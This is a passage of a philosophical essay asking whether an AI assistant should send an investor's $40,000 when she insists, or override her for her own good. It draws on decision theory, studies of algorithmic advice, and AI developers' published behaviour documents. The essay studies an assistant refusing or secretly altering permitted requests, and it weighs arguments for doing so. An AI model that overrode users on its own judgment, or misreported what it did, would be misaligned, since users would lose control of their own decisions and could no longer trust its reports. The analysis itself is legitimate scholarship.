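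Teaching complicated rules to an AI may well take much less effort than teaching them to people, because developers can train a model once and copy it, whereas parents have to start again with every child. People could also keep their simpler code, since some versions of rule-consequentialism allow different rules for different groups. The reply is therefore much weaker for AI, but it still has some force, because a model can learn a rule slightly different from the intended one, and this is harder to detect when the rule has more exceptions. Users also have to understand the rule well enough to know what will happen to their money.

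Self-serving exceptions are still a danger. A human trustee who can refuse payments "for her own good" will be tempted to do so when it suits him. An assistant has no financial interests of its own, and it might apply an exception more even-handedly than any trustee. But if the company that built it earns fees on the money in users' accounts, it has a motive to make refusals too common. That bias would be in the design of the system, where a user is less likely to notice it than in a trustee's behaviour. Smart's example assumes complete trust that the calculation is impartial, but the investor can't check whether her assistant's calculation is. A rule of sending the money whenever she insists gives the company much less room to favour itself. Strict law and independent audits could reduce this danger, so the reply depends on how well they work.

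Of the arguments for a firm rule, the one that holds up best is that people need to rely on each other's conduct. Suppose the investor tells her friend on Monday that the money will arrive on Friday, and he signs a lease. If her assistant is free to refuse, the money will arrive only if the assistant's forecast on Friday favors sending it, and a careful landlord might want the assistant's assurance as well as hers. More accurate forecasts don't solve this problem and could make it worse, because the assistant would be responding to facts that neither she nor her friend knows.

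Philosophers disagree about how much case-by-case decisions would damage trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hodgson, Hospers and Harsanyi for the view that trust would break down among people who decided everything by calculating the overall good, and Singer and Lewis for the view that it wouldn't. Either way, people's need to rely on an assistant supports having a clear rule more than it supports deference. A bank's daily transfer limit interferes with customers' plans, but they can know the limit and plan around it. An assistant that refused every transfer above $10,000 to a friend's business would be just as predictable as one that never refused. A consequentialist has to choose between those two rules by asking which leaves people better off, so the users' own knowledge and the harm of being overridden matter again.

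### One disposition, many conversations

When a human adviser makes an exception for one client, it may not affect any others. But a model talks with many users, and its developer can't train it to refuse only this investor, because the same training will tend to make it refuse every user whose situation it can't distinguish from hers. Training the model is a single act that affects all its users, so even an act-consequentialist has a reason to assess the assistant's conduct as a policy.

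This answers part of the charge of rule worship. Smart asks what to do when one *knows* that the case is an exception, but an assistant has only evidence that fits many users. Some of those users' restaurants will succeed, and other users have reasons for investing that the model leaves out, such as loyalty. A model that leaves out loyalty will make the same mistake about every loyal user, whereas human advisers who underrate it will do so to different degrees and with different clients, so their mistakes partly offset one another. People who wanted to stop others' payments could also learn what makes the assistant refuse, then use the same trick many times.

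But thinking about policies doesn't by itself favour deference. "Refuse when you are at least 95% sure that refusing would be better" is also a policy, and developers can compare its results with those of firm deference. Which does better depends partly on how often the assistant is wrong when it feels that sure. The collapse objection therefore applies to the choice between policies too. If the comparison is close, rule-consequentialists have a further reason to prefer deference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that when two codes have equal expected value, we should choose the one closer to conventional morality, because social change regularly has unexpected consequences and these usually seem to be bad. This would favour deference, since conventional morality leaves competent adults in charge of their own savings.

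### Is a superior predictor still a fantastic case?

Rule-consequentialists can also accept that their view depends on the facts and deny that this is a defect. Hare did so in *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979), answering the complaint that utilitarians would have to approve of slavery if it made people happier. In his main example, as summarised in *Slaves and Citizens*, a reply to Hare, a benevolent elite in the imaginary land of Juba runs slave plantations for the good of all, without cruel punishments, and free but impoverished people from neighbouring Camaica regularly ask to become slaves there. Hare grants that it could be right not to abolish slavery there. But he thinks it unlikely, given human nature, that masters would treat slaves humanely and avoid being gradually corrupted.

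*Slavery and Utilitarianism* (natcphd, 2013), a forum post about Hare's argument, quotes him as saying that utilitarianism is "exposed to the facts". A utilitarian can't know in advance that slavery would be wrong whatever the world was like, and has to show from history that it produces misery. Hare doesn't find this embarrassing, because he thinks moral principles are for use in the world as it is. In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he says that when we choose between principles, we should weight each case by how likely it is to arise. A far-fetched case then has almost no weight, so a principle isn't refuted because it would give the wrong result there.

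When Hare was writing, a machine that could tell when a competent adult would be better off overruled was about as far-fetched as his imaginary island of Juba. It is less far-fetched now, because AI systems forecast public events about as well as the best people do. But nobody has yet shown that a system can identify which people would benefit from being overruled on rare and important decisions. The case now falls between fantastic and ordinary, so by Hare's standard it deserves some weight and will deserve more as prediction improves. Hare also says that general principles should change when the environment changes.

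However, Hare dismissed Juba because the masters would abuse their power, not because they would be ignorant. Even if an assistant predicts well, overriding its users will benefit them only if the people who control the assistant keep using its power for the users' good, and an accurate forecast of the investor's regrets is no evidence that they will. A rule-consequentialist should therefore be slower to give up firm deference than progress in forecasting alone would suggest.

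Many people would probably think it wrong to override the investor even if the predictor were perfect and nobody could corrupt it. Hare would reply that their intuitions developed in a world without such predictors and aren't reliable guides to a world with them. This reply is a little too convenient, since it could be used to dismiss almost any intuition about an unfamiliar case. And if people had lived with accurate assistants for two generations and still found overriding repugnant, a utilitarian could hardly attribute this to inexperience. The utilitarian would have to count their repugnance as a reason against overriding, or try to talk them out of it.

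So for a rule-consequentialist, deference still depends on facts, but they are facts about how the rule works across all the cases it covers. An accurate forecast about one restaurant is no reason to abandon a rule that covers millions of users. That would require evidence that users fare better over many years when assistants can override them, even after accounting for what users stop telling the assistants and how companies use the power. These facts usually change more slowly than the prospects of a single business, and an assistant can't establish them from one conversation.

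The facts that support a firm rule can still change. Courts might reliably punish companies that refuse payments for their own profit, and long trials might show that users do better when assistants block a certain kind of investment. The best rule would then let assistants block those investments, even for users who understood the risk and had never agreed to the exception.

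## When does a firm rule do better than judging case by case?

A firm rule of deference is harder to defend by its results when the assistant has the right goal and its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Giving such an assistant the option to override its users can't make them worse off on average, leaving aside how they react to the option.

A forecaster is calibrated if its forecasts match the results on average. For example, in all the cases where a calibrated assistant forecasts that an override would leave the user better off by 3, the average gain is 3. These forecasts already subtract *c*, the wellbeing she loses by being overridden. The assistant overrides only when it forecasts a gain, so the people it overrides are better off on average, and it treats everyone else as it would under the firm rule.

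The assistant needn't be good at prediction for this to hold. If it knew nothing about its users except that overriding people usually harms them, it would forecast the same harm for everyone and never override anyone. It would then do exactly as well as the firm rule, and any further information could only help.

This is the collapse objection in numerical form. To answer it, a defender has to show that the assistant's forecasts are miscalibrated, that its goal is wrong, or that the option to override changes how people behave. Economists give similar reasons for binding governments by rules. As Cowen et al. (2000) summarise them, a government may pursue its own interests, make mistakes because its information is imperfect, or have reason to abandon a policy once people have relied on it.

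### The optimizer's curse

Forecasts that are right on average can still mislead people who act on the most promising ones. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens whenever people choose the option with the highest of several noisy estimates. In their simplest illustration, reproduced in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

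The curse can arise even with a single option, if one accepts it only when its estimated value is above zero. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change that does 1 unit of harm, again with a random error of 1. The estimate is correct on average, but about 16% of the time it is positive, and those positive estimates are too high by an average of 1.53. According to the paper, the bias grows when most proposals are harmful.

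Overrides are probably like this, since most decisions competent adults make about their own lives are better left alone. Suppose that, across all the decisions an assistant considers, the true net gain from overriding (*g* − *c*) follows a bell curve with an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 3. An override would then help in about a quarter of cases. The assistant's estimates are unbiased but have a random error with a standard deviation of 3, and the assistant overrides whenever its estimate is above 0.

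1. The estimates vary more than the true gains do, because they include the noise. Their variance is 9 + 9 = 18, so their standard deviation is 4.24. Their average is still −2.
2. An estimate above 0 is more than 0.47 standard deviations above that average, which happens in 32% of cases. On a bell curve, values beyond that point lie 1.12 standard deviations above the average, or 4.75 here. So when the assistant overrides, it expects a gain of −2 + 4.75 = 2.75.
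3. Only half of the variance in the estimates (9 out of 18) comes from real differences between cases. On average, therefore, only half of the 4.75 is real, and the true gain is −2 + 2.38 = 0.38.

When the noise has a standard deviation of 6, the variance of the estimates is 9 + 36 = 45, and only a fifth of that comes from real differences between cases. The assistant now expects to gain −2 + 6.69 = 4.69 from each override but actually gets −2 + 1.34 = −0.66 on average, so it would do better never to override anyone.

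| | Noise of 3 | Noise of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases it overrides, taking estimates at face value | 32% | 38% |
| Gain it expects per override | 2.75 | 4.69 |
| Gain it gets per override | 0.38 | −0.66 |
| Gain per case considered | 0.12 | −0.25 |
| Share of cases it overrides after correcting its estimates | 17% | 7% |
| Gain per case considered, after correction | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The worse predictor overrides more people and expects to do them more good. In this example, an assistant that takes its estimates at face value does more harm than good once the noise exceeds about 3.8. It picked out the investor who wants to put $40,000 into her friend's restaurant because its estimate for her was high, and high estimates are usually too high. This is so even though it could truthfully tell her that its estimates are neither too high nor too low on average.

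Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The correction pulls each estimate towards the average for all cases, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisier. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the prompts people give to language models, uses the standard formula, in which the share of an estimate's distance from the average that one should keep is

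*b* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true gains and *s* is that of the noise. When *s* is 3, *b* is 9/18, or a half. A raw estimate of +2 is 4 above the average of −2, so the corrected estimate is −2 + 4/2 = 0, and the assistant should override only when the raw estimate is above 2. When *s* is 6, *b* is a fifth and the raw estimate has to be above 8.

The corrected estimates are calibrated. With noise of 3, they average −2 with a standard deviation of 2.12, so 17.3% of them are above 0, and those average 1.14. Multiplying that share by that average gives 0.20 per case considered. With noise of 6, the standard deviation is 1.34, and the 6.8% of estimates above 0 average 0.59, which gives 0.04 per case.

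So the optimizer's curse is an argument against an assistant that takes its estimates at face value, but not against one that corrects them properly. Correcting them is harder than it looks, because the assistant has to know how much good or harm overriding does on average. If it thought the average was 0 when it was really −2, it would halve each estimate when the noise was 3. Positive estimates would shrink but stay positive, so it would override exactly the same people as before. The average is also hard to learn, since the assistant never sees how the other choice would have turned out.

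### Heiner's reliability condition

A developer who doubts an assistant's estimates can instead ask how often it acts when it should and how often it acts when it shouldn't. The economist Ronald Heiner proposed a test of this kind in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983). He argued that people follow rules of thumb because they can't reliably tell when to depart from them, and that an agent who responds to every change in circumstances may do worse than one with fewer options.

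Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out the condition. Let π be the probability that this is the right time for some action, *r* the probability that the agent takes it when the time is right, and *w* the probability that the agent takes it when the time is wrong. Let *G* be the gain from acting at the right time and *L* the loss from acting at the wrong time. The agent should keep the action available only if π*rG* is greater than (1 − π)*wL*, or equivalently if

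*r*/*w* > [(1 − π)/π] × (*L*/*G*)

The left side measures the agent's reliability, and the right side is the reliability required, which rises steeply as the cases where overriding is right become rarer. Suppose that overriding is right in one case in ten, that the gain from a right override equals the loss from a wrong one, and that an assistant overrides in 80% of the cases where it should. Then *r*/*w* has to exceed 9, so the assistant may wrongly override in no more than 8.9% of the other cases. If overriding is right in only one case in a hundred, that limit falls to 0.8%.

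Heiner's condition quantifies Sartorius's argument for forbidding a whole class of acts. If an exception is only rarely right, the assistant has many more chances to make it wrongly than rightly.

Langlois illustrates the choice between rules and flexibility with a game. An agent earns 3 for matching another player's move and nothing otherwise, but can always take a safe option worth 2 instead. Flexible play is better if the agent matches more than two-thirds of the time. Below that rate, the agent should take the safe option every time. An unreliable assistant is in a similar position, with deference as its safe option.

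The calibration result still stands, because a calibrated assistant automatically meets Heiner's condition. The condition lets a developer judge an assistant by its record instead of its confidence. But to apply it, the developer has to know which past overrides were right, and that requires some standard of what is good for the users.

### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

Calibration doesn't help if that standard is mistaken. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes researchers who train an agent, check that its values meet some condition, and release it if they do. Those values may pass the check without matching human values. As the agent grows more powerful, it becomes more likely to bring about whatever its own values rank highest.

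In the worked example, an assistant with no noise would override a quarter of its users and benefit them by about 1.8 each on average. But if its measure of their good leaves out loyalty to friends, as the robots in Milli and colleagues' simulations left out features that mattered, it could still do harm. If the users it overrides lose more than 1.8 in loyalty on average, they are worse off on average, even though its forecasts of income, savings and stress are all exactly right. Testing those forecasts against the same measure would not reveal the harm.

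The omission also does more damage than its average size suggests. The assistant will think that people who give up the most money for a friend are making the largest mistakes, so it will override them first. This resembles the optimizer's curse, but pulling the estimates towards the average doesn't remove the problem. An assistant with a firm rule against overriding people can still give these users poor advice, but they can ignore it.

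### How people respond to an assistant that may override them

The option to override may also harm people whom the assistant never overrides. The example already counts the loss *c*, which only overridden users bear, but this further harm falls on everyone who knows that the assistant might overrule them. The assistant leaves nearly five users alone for each one it overrides, so even a small harm to each of them adds up. With noise of 3, a calibrated assistant gains 0.20 per case considered, so the firm rule does better if the further harm averages more than 0.20 per case. An assistant with no noise would gain 0.45 per case, so a further harm above that would favour the firm rule even over a perfect predictor.

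Even a very good assistant can't take these harms into account by judging each case as it comes. When the investor asks it to send the money, she has already decided how much to tell it about her friend, based on what she expected it to do. Deferring to her now won't change what she decided.

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government that always picks the best policy for the current situation neglects how expectations of that policy affected people's earlier decisions. Patents are one of their examples. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it does the most good, but inventors who expected this would invent less.

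American law on psychotherapy offers some evidence of how large such effects can be. Protecting someone from a dangerous patient is perhaps the best reason a therapist can have for breaking a confidence, and in 1974 a Californian court held that therapists must warn people whom their patients foreseeably endanger. In 1976 it widened this into a duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* explains that this could mean warning the victim, hospitalising the patient or notifying the authorities.

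Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared states that adopted these laws at different times and in different forms, and estimated that the laws requiring therapists to give warnings raised the homicide rate by 5%. The suggested explanation is that some patients avoided treatment that would have prevented violence. If so, the exception led to more of the deaths it was meant to prevent.

This is only one study, and states didn't adopt the laws at random, though Edwards reports that the result holds up in several checks. The study also doesn't show directly what patients did. Therapists might have turned dangerous patients away for fear of being sued, which would have had the same effect on homicide. A duty to warn also isn't paternalistic, because it protects people other than the patient. Still, the study makes it plausible that a well-meant exception can do more harm than good when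 it depends on what people choose to reveal.

An assistant that may override people also depends on what they tell it. If users tell it less, its forecasts get noisier. Suppose the noise rises from 3 to 6 because people no longer mention their debts, their doubts or their friends' businesses. A calibrated assistant's gain then falls from 0.20 to 0.04 per case, a loss of four-fifths before counting any other harm.

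The result is worse if the assistant doesn't detect the increase in noise. Suppose a developer measures the noise at 3 in testing and sets the assistant to override when its raw estimate is above 2. After release, users become guarded because the assistant can override them, and the noise rises to 6, but the threshold stays at 2. The assistant was calibrated in testing but no longer is, and it now loses 0.37 per override and 0.10 per case considered.

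People also plan less well when they can't tell what an assistant will do. Koppl (2017) finds something similar in models of central banks, where discretion makes the public more uncertain and the public's reactions harder for the bank to anticipate.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove a related result about a robot that aims to help people reach a wide range of possible goals. The robot can commit to a course of action at the start. The human in the model is perfectly rational but thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out. Under these assumptions, the robot always does at least as well by committing, and usually does better.

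In the proof, the robot commits to exactly what it would have done anyway, so any plan the human might have made without the commitment still works equally well. But she now knows what the robot will do, so she may be able to find a better plan.

That proof supports commitment more than deference, because a robot that would have refused some of her requests commits itself to refusing them. An investor who read a published list of payments that an assistant will block would also know what to keep quiet about. The effect on what people confide is therefore the better argument for deference.

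Keeping the commitment matters too. Cowen et al. point out that if a government relaxes a rule, people may become less certain about future policy than if the rule had never existed. A company that promised firm deference and then made exceptions could likewise leave its users less certain about how its AI will act than if it had promised nothing.

An AI under a firm rule to obey can still ask for confirmation first. Heitzig and Potham also examine how often a robot should do this when a person sometimes gives the wrong order by mistake. With a 10% chance of a mistake at each step and a 1% discount for each step of delay, the best robot asks once and then obeys. By their formula, asking once raises the person's discounted chance of getting what she wanted from 0.89 to 0.96, while asking a second time lowers it slightly. An assistant can therefore catch a mistyped sum without overriding anyone.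 This reduces the benefit one can claim for overrides, though asking for confirmation doesn't prevent considered decisions from turning out badly.

### When people depart from the forecast

Much research suggests that people who reject statistical predictions usually do worse. In "Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment" (1989), the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed nearly a hundred comparisons between experts' judgments and simple statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better in almost all of them. Experts who could change a formula's answer tended to do worse than if they had left it alone.

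Departing from a formula is sometimes justified. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. However, experts too often decided that a case was this kind of exception.

NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) found much the same among bail judges. Judges in one American city could see an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release each defendant before trial, and were free to reject it. They detained 12% of the low-risk defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of the high-risk defendants whom it would have detained. The misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if they had released the same share of defendants by following the algorithm.

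Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. The weaker judges became less willing to release unrelated defendants after hearing a case in which someone had committed a serious violent crime while on release. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seem to have used relevant information that it lacked, such as whether a defendant had a drug problem.

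An investor who hears an accurate forecast and rejects it may be making the same mistake as most of those judges. If so, the worked example overrates her decision, because its average of −2 assumes that people's own decisions are usually much better for them than what the assistant would impose. With an average of −1, a calibrated assistant with noise of 3 would gain 0.44 per case, and with an average of 0 it would gain 0.85. The harm from people's reactions would have to be two to four times larger before the firm rule did better.

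Giving people an algorithm's advice may not make them as accurate as the algorithm. In one experiment described in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did much worse than the algorithm. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that people who have watched an algorithm make a mistake often discount its later forecasts, even when it still predicts better than people do.

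But this research may not fully apply to the investor. The judges were predicting how strangers would behave, and the results were on record, so an algorithm could learn from them. She is deciding about her own money and a friend, and much of what she knows isn't in any file. In that respect she resembles the better judges and the college advisers in a trial at Georgia State University. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* also reports that about two-thirds of those advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm didn't have. *Man and machine* adds that reviewers rated one body of evidence in this area as weak because more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias.

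The research therefore applies best to factual questions, such as whether the restaurant will survive its first two years. For those questions, the investor should probably trust a good forecast over her own impression. The research is much less relevant to how much she should be willing to lose for a friend.

The experts and judges did badly because they had a sound general rule but saw too many exceptions to it. An assistant that overrides people could make the same mistake. If people are usually better off when others leave their choices to them, deference is the sound general rule, and each override treats a case as an exception. A machine may be better than a tired judge at spotting real exceptions, since it needn't be swayed by the previous case. But that needs to be shown, and a good record of predicting bail violations or restaurant closures wouldn't be enough.

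### When the rule loses

A randomised trial could test whether an assistant is calibrated. Nobody can see how one person would have fared under the other choice, but calibration concerns the average result among cases with the same forecast, which a trial can measure. Each time the assistant forecast a gain from overriding a user, chance would decide whether it did so. If the users it overrode ended up better off than those it didn't, by about the amount it had forecast, one of the main reasons for the firm rule would no longer hold.

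Such a trial would be hard to run. Researchers would have to ask competent adults before overriding them, and people who volunteer to be overruled probably mind it less than others do, so the trial would underestimate *c*. The rare decisions that matter most would also take years to produce results.

The same trial isn't enough to verify the assistant's goal, because overrides that damaged friendships would count as successes if the measure of wellbeing left out loyalty. Researchers would have to score the results by standards the developer hadn't used to build the assistant, including the participants' own accounts of how their lives had gone.

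Tossing a coin for each decision also wouldn't show how people respond to the assistant's power to override them, since everyone in the trial would know that it might. That requires comparing whole groups of users whose assistants can override them with groups whose assistants can't, much as Edwards compared states.

A firm rule can lose its advantage sooner when the stakes are high. Suppose that one case in a thousand is a disaster in which an override would bring a net gain of 300, and that the assistant recognises 90% of these. Overriding in those cases adds an average of 0.27 per case considered, more than all the ordinary overrides put together. Heiner's condition also becomes much easier to meet. If a mistaken override causes a loss of 2, *r*/*w* has to exceed only 6.7, compared with 999 if gains and losses were equal. The assistant could then wrongly override more than one user in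 eight and still do more good than harm, if people didn't react to its having that power.

These figures suggest a narrow exception, in which the assistant overrides users only when it forecasts a large gain. Suppose that, in the original example with noise of 3, a calibrated assistant overrides only when its corrected forecast is above 2, instead of above 0. It then overrides 3% of users instead of 17%, but keeps more than 40% of the benefit (0.08 out of 0.20 per case).

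Whether the narrow exception beats the firm rule depends on what makes people guarded. If they become guarded in proportion to how often the assistant overrides them, the narrow exception avoids most of the harm. Suppose the broad option to override harms users by 0.25 per case and benefits them by only 0.20, so it does worse than the firm rule. The narrow exception would harm them by about 0.04 and benefit them by 0.08, so it would do better than either. But if people become guarded because the assistant can override them at all, the narrow exception does the full 0.25 of harm and is worse than both. The homicide study gives reason to worry about this second possibility. Very few patients ever threaten to kill anyone, yet a duty that applied only to them may have kept enough people out of treatment to cause additional deaths.

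## What grounds do AI developers give for deference?

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how they want their models to behave. Under both, a model that thinks a user is making a mistake should usually leave the decision to the user. The companies' reasons have more to do with respect and agency than with the chance that the model is wrong, so better prediction would weaken only some of them.

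### OpenAI's Model Spec

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation and explains it as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

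*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the passage closest to the contingency objection. In it, OpenAI says that a model which follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations its users didn't foresee. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment, "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI therefore wants the model to consider how a user might respond to new information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think again. If she is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it. It must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

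This rule still applies when the prediction is accurate. Even if a woman is certain to accept a job next week, nobody may sign the contract for her now, because she hasn't accepted it yet. OpenAI's reasoning here is much closer to the Kantian reply than to the wellbeing argument, and its phrase about substituting judgment nearly repeats Shiffrin's definition of paternalism. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a related reason for having models follow instructions instead of their own view of the good: the company doesn't want to decide moral questions for everyone. More accurate forecasts about restaurants wouldn't give it more standing to do so.

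The five values leave some room for overriding people, though. An assistant meant to strengthen agency could argue that keeping the investor's $40,000 in the bank will leave her more able to act for herself later, as Dworkin argued about the man who sells himself into slavery. Harm minimisation includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and the investor is one of the people who will bear them. Mowshowitz says the values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have answers that several principles support at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An investor who has heard the forecast twice and still says yes is a much harder case than the angry email, where asking "are you sure?" takes a few seconds and most people would welcome it.

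OpenAI can also change the rule. It says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values better as they get smarter and take more consequential actions. So far it has used this reasoning to give models more latitude to interpret requests, but not to refuse them. If the restaurant lost its lease after the investor gave her instruction, a model that interpreted the instruction well would check with her before paying.

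### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies more on the model's judgment and less on rules. Anthropic asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life and to care about her long-term wellbeing. These can conflict when someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to herself. Anthropic says Claude should then weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour her autonomy.

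In Groll's terms, this makes the investor's decision substantially decisive. It counts for a lot, but it is weighed against everything else, as Carl's refusal of the feeding tube was. Anthropic doesn't say that the preference for autonomy should weaken as Claude gets better at prediction. But if Claude is weighing the investor's welfare against their autonomy, a more certain forecast of a larger loss adds weight to welfare, and the word "generally" allows for cases in which welfare outweighs autonomy.

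Better forecasts would do less to weaken some of Anthropic's other reasons for deference. It describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and whether they are doesn't depend on how the decision turns out. It also says that helping people on their own terms makes society reflect a wider range of interests and keeps power more evenly spread. This reason concerns the effects of a general policy of deference, and better prediction might even strengthen it, since a company whose assistant reliably steered millions of people's savings would have a great deal of power.

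Anthropic ties one form of deference to the reliability of its models. It wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI, because training may have given Claude flawed values that Claude can't detect. It expects to allow AI systems more independence as people come to trust them. That trust has to rest on evidence people can check, so Claude's own confidence wouldn't be enough, even if Claude were right. Anthropic also says this priority shouldn't depend on Claude doubting its own judgment. This avoids the problem in the off-switch game, where a robot stops deferring as soon as it is sure.

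But the priority on oversight protects people's control over AI, and does little to protect the investor's control over her savings. An assistant that openly declines to send a payment hasn't resisted correction or hidden anything from its developers. So Anthropic's strongest commitment to deference doesn't settle her case, which depends on how welfare is weighed against autonomy.

The table applies both documents to the ways an assistant could respond to her request.

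| The assistant's response | Under OpenAI's Model Spec | Under Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Sends $40,000 and keeps its forecast to itself | Misses a chance to help her reflect | Withholds something she would probably want to know |
| Gives its forecast, then sends the money if she insists | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Holds the payment for a month, or refuses it, for her own good | Substitutes its judgment for hers | Hard to justify unless the loss would be very large |
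| Secretly sends $15,000 | Dishonest, and substitutes its judgment for hers | Dishonest, whatever the size of the loss |

The two companies would therefore usually want their AI to do the same thing. They differ most when she risks a loss large enough to ruin her, because OpenAI's passage on prediction still favours her decision, while Anthropic's weighing might not.

An assistant may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the investor's wellbeing. OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models direct how they behave, within limits, so a bank could tell its assistant to hold every large transfer. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A refusal on those grounds isn't paternalism, but the investor is still refused and may be unable to tell the difference.

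### Handing decisions back

OpenAI has admitted that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, Newsroom America reports. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how assistants actually behave, testing 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that support human agency, using 3,000 simulated requests. One AI model wrote the requests and another scored the answers, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. The researchers compared a subset of these scores with the judgments of 468 people. Support for agency was low to moderate overall, and it didn't consistently improve as models became more capable or better at following instructions.

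In the Defer Important Decisions test, a user asks the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says she will act on the answer. A model does well if it hands the decision back to her. Models did this consistently in early trials, so the researchers added arguments for why the model should decide, such as the user being under stress. The final test therefore measures whether a model still hands the decision back when pressed to decide.

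"Defer" has an unusual meaning here, because the user has already decided to let the model choose. If the model refuses because she would be better off deciding for herself, it overrides that decision for her own good. Valdman's argument for outsourcing decisions suggests that refusing could sometimes be a mistake. Someone choosing between two flats she likes equally, after a month of viewings, may have good reason to let an assistant pick.

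Sturgeon and colleagues give two reasons for the test, and the contingency objection applies only to the first. They assume that current language models shouldn't make consequential decisions based on one brief exchange. That reason would no longer apply to a much better model with years of a user's messages. They also want the user to remain the ultimate source of her own actions, which philosophers call "sourcehood". A better model would threaten this as much as a bad one.

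Another of the six tests is closer to the restaurant case. The simulated user must choose between a very unusual value she holds, such as a liking for palindromes, and something conventional, such as money. A model loses points if it steers her towards the money. Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but did worst on this test, even though Anthropic wants Claude to take people's projects seriously, however idiosyncratic. An assistant with the same tendency might keep telling the investor about her savings when her concern is her friend. But loyalty is a much more familiar value than a liking for palindromes, so a model might recognise it more readily. The test also covers only what a model writes, so it can't show whether the model would block a payment.

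### Conversations that people liked

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations between Claude and real users, who can have regrets, unlike simulated users. The software they used summarises chats without showing researchers the raw text. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, lead her to let Claude make value judgments for her, or lead her to act against her own values. They call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards.

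Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest, and it supplied complete messages with emojis and told them what time to send each one. Others treated Claude as a master or guru, told it that it knew better than they did, and asked its permission for everyday decisions, including financial ones.

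In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Among the rated conversations, the share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but the models may have changed, or different people may have begun leaving ratings.

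A high rating doesn't prove that an exchange was bad for someone, and Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. But users mostly rate how an answer seems before they see its consequences. If a developer used ratings to measure what is good for users, an assistant could predict the ratings with perfect calibration and still fail to predict what is good for them. The developer couldn't rely on a model trained to stand in for users' ratings either. The researchers tested a preference model, a system that scores answers during training, which its developers had explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

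An assistant trained on ratings probably wouldn't override the investor, since people who want to send money rarely rate a refusal highly. It would be more likely to praise her plan and send the $40,000, which defers to her but doesn't help her decide. A developer who sees this problem will want a better measure, such as whether users endorse the outcome a year later. But the same measure that reveals when users were wrong to be pleased with the assistant can also reveal when they were wrong to insist on their plans. The more weight a developer gives to people's long-term good, the more it needs a separate reason not to override them.

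Sharma and colleagues give a partial ground for deference. They hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own value judgments risks disempowering people, however good its intentions. But their definition of disempowerment concerns outcomes. People are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions, including those others take on their behalf, conflict with their values. Suppose the investor cares most about her children's education and is about to spend the money for it on the restaurant. If the AI refused to help, the outcome might fit her values better. The definition alone doesn't explain why refusing would be wrong, and Conly would say that it isn't.

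### Systems built to promote flourishing

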